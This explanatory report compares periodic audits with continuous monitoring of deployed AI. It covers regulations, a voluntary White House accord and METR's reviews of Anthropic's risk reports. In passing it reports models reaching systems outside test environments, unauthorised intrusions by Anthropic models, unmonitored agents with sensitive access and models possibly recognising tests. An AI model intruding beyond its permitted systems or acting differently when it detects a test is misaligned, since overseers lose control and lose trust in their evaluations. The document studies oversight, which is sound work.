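# Periodic compliance audits and continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems

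## What are periodic audits and continuous monitoring, and how can we tell whether either works?

Organisations have two main ways of checking that a deployed AI system still behaves acceptably. In a periodic audit, someone outside the team responsible for the system examines it against stated criteria at set intervals, often once a year. Continuous monitoring is frequent, mostly automated measurement of a system in use, with alerts that someone must act on. Both practices existed before they were applied to AI. Auditors have traditionally tested records and procedures on a cycle, and *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) dates the idea of continuous auditing to 1989.

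Regulators, auditors and engineers disagree about how useful either practice is. The overview *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes a large gap between the attention AI auditing attracts and the research on whether its procedures work. The longest record of both practices comes from US federal cybersecurity, where agencies have received yearly scores since the early 2000s.

### What an auditor reads and what a monitor records

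In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency rents an AI model from a vendor to sort incoming claims into three queues: pay now, send to a caseworker, or return to the claimant as incomplete. In March the vendor changes the model, which then starts returning claims whose medical evidence is a scanned, handwritten letter, although the agency has changed nothing. Engineers call this drift, a change in a system's behaviour or performance after its last test. If claimants lose money as a result, it is also an incident, an event in which a system causes harm, suffers a breach or acts outside its permitted bounds.

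The yearly auditor arrives in October. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use a scheme that sorts an auditor's evidence into four kinds. They write about companies that build the most advanced models, but the scheme fits the agency well enough:

- structural: the organisation chart, the AI policy, the minutes of the meeting that approved the model;
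- procedural: the caseworkers' written instructions, the test plan, the system's documentation;
- operational: interviews, walkthroughs, the register of incidents;
- technical: logs, test results, the settings of the running system.

A document-based review is one whose evidence is mainly policies, forms, attestations and interviews, so it makes little use of the technical material.

The auditor spends much of their time on controls, which are safeguards that a rule or standard requires, such as access limits, logging or testing before release. Suppose one of the agency's controls requires a caseworker to look at every claim before it goes back as incomplete, and the claims manager to sign a form each month confirming that this happened. The form is a compliance artifact, a document that satisfies a requirement whether or not the risk it describes has fallen. The manager signs the same form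 whether a caseworker spends three minutes on each claim or clicks "confirm" forty times in a row. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between a control's design and its operation. Policies and procedures can show that a control was designed sensibly, but the auditor needs incident records, walkthroughs or logs to tell whether it operates.

A monitor works from telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. For each claim the agency could log the attached documents, the model version, the queue chosen, the response time, any error, and whether a caseworker overruled the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. Translated to the agency, they would look roughly like this:

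| Category | What the agency might record |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of claims in the right queue |
| Operational | Downtime and slow responses |
| Human factors | How often caseworkers overrule the model |
| Security | Doctored documents meant to fool the model |
| Compliance | Whether a caseworker opened each claim before its return |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of claimants wait longer than others |

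A daily count of returned claims would jump within days of the vendor's change in March. If the agency logs only downtime and response times, its dashboard will show no problem through October and beyond.

One participant in those workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For computer security, NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk. A weekly measurement can therefore qualify where little changes within a week.

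### How often a check happens, and what it examines

Arguments about audits and monitoring tend to merge two separate questions. How often does anyone check? And does the check examine documents or behaviour? All four combinations are possible at the agency:

| | Documents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | An auditor reads the AI policy, the approval form and twelve signed monthly confirmations | An auditor puts 500 prepared claims through the live system and compares the queues with the right answers |
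| Constantly | A dashboard shows which policies have a current signature, who has finished training and which approvals expire soon | A program counts returned claims every day and alerts the claims manager when the share jumps |

Yearly tests of behaviour like the imaginary agency's have been run on real systems. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked commercial language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. The tests ran in September 2025 and again in September 2026, with identical prompts for the one model that was still available under the same name. They did not examine policies or forms. An auditor can also examine behaviour by reading a system's past decisions. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment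 agency, which used a vendor's platform to search for and filter job-seekers.

A constantly updated dashboard of paperwork may well be called continuous monitoring, though strictly it isn't, because it doesn't measure a system in use. NIST's (2011) bulletin on continuous monitoring for federal agencies lists both verifying compliance with requirements and assessing whether security controls still work, and a programme could put most of its effort into either. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, includes rules about records, such as that each approval to deploy must have a named authoriser, a date and an expiry. Software could check those fields every minute, but the framework itself states that meeting the rules does not show that the system is safe.

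Auditing more often won't fix an audit that examines the wrong evidence. If October's auditor misses the handwritten letters, reading the same signed forms every week won't reveal them. Test claims would reveal the fault, provided that some of them contain handwritten letters, and how often the agency runs them would then determine whether it learns of the fault in April or in October. Events can also trigger checks. *R-BED* provides for reassessment after particular events, and the agency could retest whenever its vendor announces a change.

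### Prediction, detection, correction

"Does it work?" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another.

A check predicts failures if better scores go with fewer failures. To test this, a researcher needs scores for many systems or many years, and a count of failures that does not come from the check itself. An agency that handles ten times as many claims will probably have more failures whatever its score, so the fair comparison is failures per thousand claims.

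We can judge detection by the share of failures a check finds and how soon it finds them. Coverage is the share of possible failures that the check is able to detect at all. Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to its discovery by someone able to act, so an alert that nobody opens doesn't count as detection. The total number of failures is hard to know because nobody has a list of the ones that were missed. Researchers have to estimate it from other sources, such as appeals, complaints and court cases, or plant known faults and count how many the check finds.

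Correction means that findings lead to repairs. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* lists staff analysing and responding to monitoring output as an outcome of its monitoring step. However, a participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had flagged an anomaly.

Some invented numbers show how detection and correction combine. Suppose the claims system has 20 distinct failures in a year. The monitor's data could reveal 12 of them, a coverage of 60 per cent. It raises alerts for 9, staff read 6 of those alerts, and they repair 2 of the faults. The share of all failures that the check removes is the share detected multiplied by the share of detected failures that staff repair:

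6/20 × 2/6 = 1/10

Better sensors that raised alerts for all 12 would leave the result at one tenth if staff still read six and repaired two.

A check can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it can predict failures without detecting any. Offices with enough money and stable staff may both write good documents and run their systems well, so their high scores would predict few failures even if no reviewer had ever found one. Pushing a struggling office to improve its documents would then raise its score without reducing its failures.

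A review can also detect faults without its score predicting later performance. If a reviewer finds serious faults and gives a low mark, and the agency repairs everything, the agency will have few problems the next year despite the low score, because the review worked. Better detection can make an organisation look worse, since an agency that starts counting wrongly returned claims will report more of them than one that never checks.

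Correcting the problems a review finds does little to show that the review works. A reviewer who finds thirty missing signatures may see all thirty supplied within a month, a perfect repair rate, while the handwritten letters keep going back to claimants. An organization can also know about a problem and fail to fix it. Gomez and colleagues recount that the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers breached it in 2017 through vulnerabilities that it knew about and had not patched.

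### The case against each

Critics of the yearly review say its findings go out of date. Minkkinen and colleagues point out that a system can comply on the day of the audit but not later, and that AI systems change much faster than people can audit them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which concerns systems that AI companies use in-house, adds that many small changes between assessments can together alter a system's capabilities considerably. This also weakens event-triggered review, since each change may look too minor to trigger one.

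In Facchini's experiment, the model's overall pattern of bias had changed after a year (p = 0.005 in a joint test of nine effects), although no single effect survived the strictest statistical correction. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change. This is fairly good evidence of change over a year for one model in one task, but it gives little indication of how fast the change came. Perhaps more practically important, three of the four models audited in 2025 were no longer available for the same test, because their providers had retired them or withdrawn them from the original access route. An agency with last year's certificate for any of those three could no longer have used the certified system in the same way.

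The other complaint is that yearly reviews reward paperwork. A team that knows the auditor will ask for a policy has much more reason to write one than to check whether anyone follows it.

Defenders of the yearly review can accept much of this criticism. The complaint about paperwork doesn't apply to a review that tests the system's behaviour, though its findings still go out of date. Documents and interviews can also reveal facts that telemetry does not, such as who has the authority to switch off the claims model, or whether a claimant can appeal to a person. These arrangements change slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", but still proposes examining governance and safety culture only once or twice a year and keeping automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. The prospect of an audit may also prevent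 failures before the auditor arrives, but none of the three tests would detect that effect without similar unaudited systems for comparison.

The main objection to monitoring is that it can find only what somebody built it to measure. At an agency in Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found that women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A monitor tracking that ratio would have raised no alert. For jobs in the middle salary band, though, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men. Other steps could not be measured because there was no record of the keywords that staff searched with, the candidates whom the platform filtered out, or the reasons for a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, nonetheless argues for continuous evaluation alongside audits,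 because the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, and an audit in either year alone would have missed the change.

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops had names for this kind of problem, including the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data happen to be available. Another was Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people are under pressure to meet it. The law applies to dashboards as much as to audit scores. If the agency judges its claims team on the share of returned claims, the team can lower that share by sending doubtful claims to an overloaded caseworker queue instead of returning them.

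Monitoring also tends to lack independence. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, treats continuous monitoring as management's job. When internal auditors do similar work, it is called continuous auditing, and the guide has them test management's monitoring as well. Brundage and colleagues think an internal audit department is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. But outside auditors seldom have the constant access that continuous checking needs, which is why Minkkinen and colleagues expected continuous auditing to suit internal auditors best.

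Some industries combine the two. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and a US bank regulator, which keeps staff permanently on site at the largest banks. It proposes a similar arrangement for leading AI companies. This costs both sides more, and inspectors who spend years beside the people they inspect may become less objective. As one remedy, the paper suggests having colleagues who do not work on site periodically review the findings.

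## What do current AI rules and commitments require, and how often?

No single rule covers every deployed AI system. The checks that a system faces depend on where it runs, what it does, and how large a company built it. Several regimes apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest and most capable models. The main ones stood as follows in December 2026:

| Regime | Subject | Checker | Interval | Main evidence | Public output |
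|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US agencies using high-impact AI | The agency itself | Before use, then "ongoing" | Tests, impact assessment, monitoring | Yearly list of AI uses; summaries of waivers |
| EU AI Act: conformity assessment | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider | Before sale and after substantial changes | Technical documentation | Database entry for most listed uses |
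| EU AI Act: Article 72 | The same providers | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Data from use | None routinely |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The developer | Yearly review; quarterly risk summaries | Safety framework, own assessments | Framework; report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The developer, under a new state office | Yearly review | Safety framework, incident reports | Framework |
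| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Independent auditor | Within the year before use | Selection rates by sex and race | Summary of results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Any organisation that applies | Certification body | Yearly visits; renewal every three years | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Usually just the certificate |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six AI companies | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No interval set | Left open | Roadmap for controls |

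### High-risk uses in Washington and Brussels

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The model at the benefits agency with the three claims queues would probably qualify if the agency were federal.

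Before using such a system, the agency must test it, write an impact assessment, and have a colleague who did not work on the system review the assessment. It must then monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects, train the staff who operate it, keep a human able to intervene, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing.

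The memorandum leaves the frequency of monitoring to each agency. An agency could comply by counting returned claims daily or, arguably, by having a reviewer look at a sample every six months. The memorandum also does not provide for a yearly evaluation by an independent auditor, which federal law requires for agencies' cybersecurity.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system and to monitor it afterwards. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or deciding who receives public benefits, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines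 its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. An outside body takes part in the assessment for some biometric systems and many regulated products.

A provider does not have to repeat the assessment every year. It has to reassess the system only after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The vendor's March update might not count as one, since nobody intended to change how the model treats handwritten letters.

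Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs after sale, throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, hold much of that data. They must also monitor how the system operates and tell the provider about risks.

Companies do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Evidence on whether Article 72 monitoring finds failures is therefore unlikely before 2028.

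### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of risks from their in-house use of models.

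The law does not require an outside audit. A company has to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but it could lawfully say that it rarely uses them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to the Californian law after amendments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery for most incidents. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

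The federal government may challenge both laws. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to evaluate state AI laws for conflicts with national policy and to contest them in court.

### A yearly bias audit and a three-year certificate

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a conventional periodic audit. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results, though researchers have found few such postings.

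The audit rests on a simple calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share selected in each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and divides it by the share in the category selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In the Barcelona figures from the previous section, 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men were shortlisted for jobs in the middle salary band, which would give women a ratio of 0.79. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its audit duty, although it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws. The city's rules also don't require a breakdown by salary band, so an audit could miss a gap like the one in Barcelona.

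The auditor normally uses records of the tool's real decisions, but may use test data if there are too few records. The audit is therefore a yearly but narrow examination of the tool's behaviour. It would not detect a tool that rejects good candidates from every group equally.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, instead covers an organisation's management system for AI: its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for improvement. A certification body reviews the documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. It returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full assessment after three years. The standard requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, but sets no acceptable error rate for any model. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for dealing with faults like the one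 in the claims system, but not that its model sorts claims correctly.

### The White House accord

The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page agreement on controls for frontier models. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The agreement is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

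Five of the signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The sixth is Elon Musk's AI company, named as xAI in reports of the signing and as SpaceX in a White House statement in December. Both names refer to the same business because SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026. It now operates as SpaceXAI, and Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

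The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
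2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

As background to the clause about hacking, Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

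On paper this design answers some of the usual complaints about audits. It asks whether controls operate, where a document-based review might only establish that they exist. Two of the four layers also include repair, which the Californian framework duties largely leave to the company. But the accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

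| What each company owes | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that those controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

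Oddly, the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards they would check against are due. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, before there is any record of whether anyone follows them. The board date is also less firm than the others, because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim to" hold that meeting.

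Under the same statement, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas under the September text the auditor would assess whether the company's controls work. Monitoring models requires regular access to data from live systems, but an auditor could assess controls by visiting once a year and reading the internal team's reports. The December deadlines don't settle which of these the companies will hire an auditor to do.

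Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still have met the deadline. The dated commitments also set no interval for repeat audits and no qualifications for auditors, and they don't require companies to publish the findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which leaves much of the drafting to the firms that will be audited. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole", Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments.

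The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in response that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord states that its measures might eventually become law. Until then, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. That risk may have some influence because the deadlines are public and easy to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

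### A bill that would license the auditors

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would fill several of these gaps. Its text, dated 22 July 2026, provides for two kinds of outside check.

The first is a yearly compliance audit. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework, as in California, and hire a third party each year to check whether they comply with it. The developer and auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, though the developer could pay for the audit.

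A company with a weak framework can still do well in such an audit. The bill therefore adds an assessment for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. A verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce would judge whether the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and handling of detected risks are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a great deal of discretion.

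The licensing rules would give verifiers an incentive to be thorough. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It could also lose its licence for using obsolete methods. None of the regimes in the table ties an auditor's right to practise so directly to whether its verdicts prove correct.

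The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn. Duball reported on 30 September that Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation and that Trump still opposed a federal statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

### Which duties need data from live use?

An organization can meet many of these requirements without examining a running system. Documents are enough to publish a framework and review it every year, compile the federal inventory of AI uses, issue a written waiver, and complete most of the first stage of ISO certification. The EU's self-assessment and California's reports on new models also require test results, but a company can produce those before release.

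Incident reporting depends in practice on live data, but the laws regulate only what happens after a developer discovers an incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred. The EU's general limit for serious incidents is 15 days from when the company becomes aware of one. If a model starts causing harm on 1 March and the developer notices on 1 September, a report that reaches California on 10 September is on time, despite the six-month delay in detection. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report, and these deadlines alone won't reveal that its monitoring is poor.

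Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year, normally using records of real decisions. If a hiring tool drifts the day after its audit, the employer can keep using it for almost twelve months before the next audit is due.

M-25-21, Article 72 and the first layer of the accord all require ongoing monitoring of a system in use, but none sets a minimum coverage, a maximum detection delay or a list of measurements that every system must record. The agency, provider or signatory decides these, so a monitor that tracks only downtime might be accepted until an official or auditor asks what it leaves out.

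The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone before an audit. If the benefits agency kept its logs for only six months, an auditor arriving in October would find no entries from the week in March when the model began returning handwritten letters.

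## Do document-based AI reviews find real failures?

Few reviews of AI systems have a public record full enough for outsiders to judge what they found. The two fullest records cover New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools and reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. METR's reviewers found serious weaknesses in the AI company Anthropic's case that its models pose little danger, in one instance by reading a single document. In New York, employers have published so few audits that researchers can't tell how much bias the audits detect.

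### New York City's missing audits

Under Local Law 144, the public sees only two documents, a summary of audit results and a notice that tells candidates about the tool. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for both, as a job-seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit that an applicant could find.

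This is not a compliance rate, because each employer decides whether its own tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if, roughly, its score is the only basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or is used to override a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that it needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone.

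The same count is therefore consistent with very different compliance rates. If only 18 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, all of them complied, but if 200 did, the rate was 9 per cent. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where investigators find nothing and cannot tell under the law whether the employer violated it or was exempt.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above the 0.8 warning level. Perhaps most hiring tools in the city select candidates from different demographic groups at similar rates. But employers with poor results may have withheld them, dropped the tool, or concluded that the law didn't apply. If an employer dropped a biased tool after an audit, the law would have succeeded, but an outside researcher couldn't distinguish that employer from one that never had an audit.

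New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases (New York State Comptroller's office, 2025, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*). The department otherwise relied on complaints and received two in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

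Two teams rarely check the same companies, and the gap between one case and 17 suggests that the city's reviewers were missing a lot. However, both teams looked for missing or inadequate audits and notices, and neither measured whether the tools treated candidates unfairly. The 17 cases are also only potential ones, partly because the state's auditors had to guess which tools the law covers. Neither study followed audited tools over time, so they don't show whether a good ratio predicts fair treatment the next year or whether a bad one leads to repairs.

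### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes a long report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run undetected through a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It also lists weak points in its own case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports each claim.

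*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a document-based review in the strict sense, because the reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report. They did the review for METR in October and describe it as "relatively lightweight".

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but for a different reason than Anthropic gave. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the verdict may not hold for more capable models,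 and Anthropic releases new models several times a year.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public report would probably have rated it too highly. Reading documents can therefore reveal a weakness in a monitoring system, provided the reviewer gets the right documents.

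METR found gaps in an argument and signs of a weak safeguard. These are failures of control that may or may not lead to an incident, and METR had not caught a model causing harm. It also depended on Anthropic to write an honest and complete internal report. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

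METR's earlier reviews show that a conclusion can depend heavily on evidence from outside the document. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of its models. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted earlier METR research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. They also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no".

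METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. In March, METR (2026) had also found some supporting claims weak in a report on the same model's sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. In both cases METR found flaws by reading the report, but its confidence that the model was safe came largely from how the model had behaved.

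After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to match the expected changes. This is some evidence that the review led to corrections, but not yet that it reduced risk, because correcting a miscounted survey makes a report more accurate without making the model safer.

One of METR's objections in May, which went beyond the survey, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it. METR raised the issue again in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because METR made both judgements, an independent measure of the speed-up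 would be better evidence that its May objection was a successful prediction.

### More access, less published evidence

For the November review, METR received extensive internal data as well as a private version of the report. Anthropic had announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The October reviewers had started under older terms, which let Anthropic veto their review or remove any part of it, although it removed nothing.

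METR had wider access in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders saw less of the evidence. Although METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

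Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Companies can reasonably answer that publishing some of this evidence would help competitors or attackers. Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is currently the right model, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. If she is right, the public would learn little from an auditor confirming them. She would rather have investigators test new hypotheses about risk than check those claims.

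Preparing for an outside review can also lead a developer to find failures itself. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for unauthorised intrusions by its models had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained a fourth incident. A count of reviewers' findings would leave out discoveries like this.

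The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the August risk report disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports during those months, but the pilot review by METR (2025) and the March review both dealt with sabotage by the models themselves. The lapse was outside the scope of those reviews, so it is little evidence of how well METR examined what it did cover.

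The August report disclosed other lapses, several of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. In another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Readers can learn of real failures from such a document, but only if someone at the company already knew about them and chose to write them down.

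### How a framework turns into paperwork, in simulation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Many organisations know of it, and a team can easily create policies and committees that match its headings. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) investigated where organisations get stuck between creating these and reducing risk.

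The study used a language model, GPT-5.5, to simulate staff at a consumer lender rather than studying real organisations. The model played four roles: a top executive, the executive of a business line, a middle manager, and the owner of the AI system. In each role, it was asked to apply the framework to one of two systems, either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant that helps staff assess applications. Each answer addressed one of three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff gradually relying too much on the system. The model answered five times for every combination, giving 120 answers in total (4 × 2 × 3 × 5).

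A language model then graded the answers against a fixed rubric. An answer showed "governance value" if the proposed work would help the organisation see a problem, decide who should act, or get it corrected. To count as plausible risk reduction, it also had to explain how the action would make harm less likely or less severe. Each cell below covers 20 answers:

| Problem | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | AI assistant: governance value | AI assistant: risk reduction |
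|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly justified refusal | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Apparent group disparity | 13 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Growing over-reliance | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable local tasks, but only 57 showed governance value and only 22 showed plausible risk reduction. The characters could all produce the controls and documentation, but many answers didn't link that work to a decision by someone with the power to change the system.

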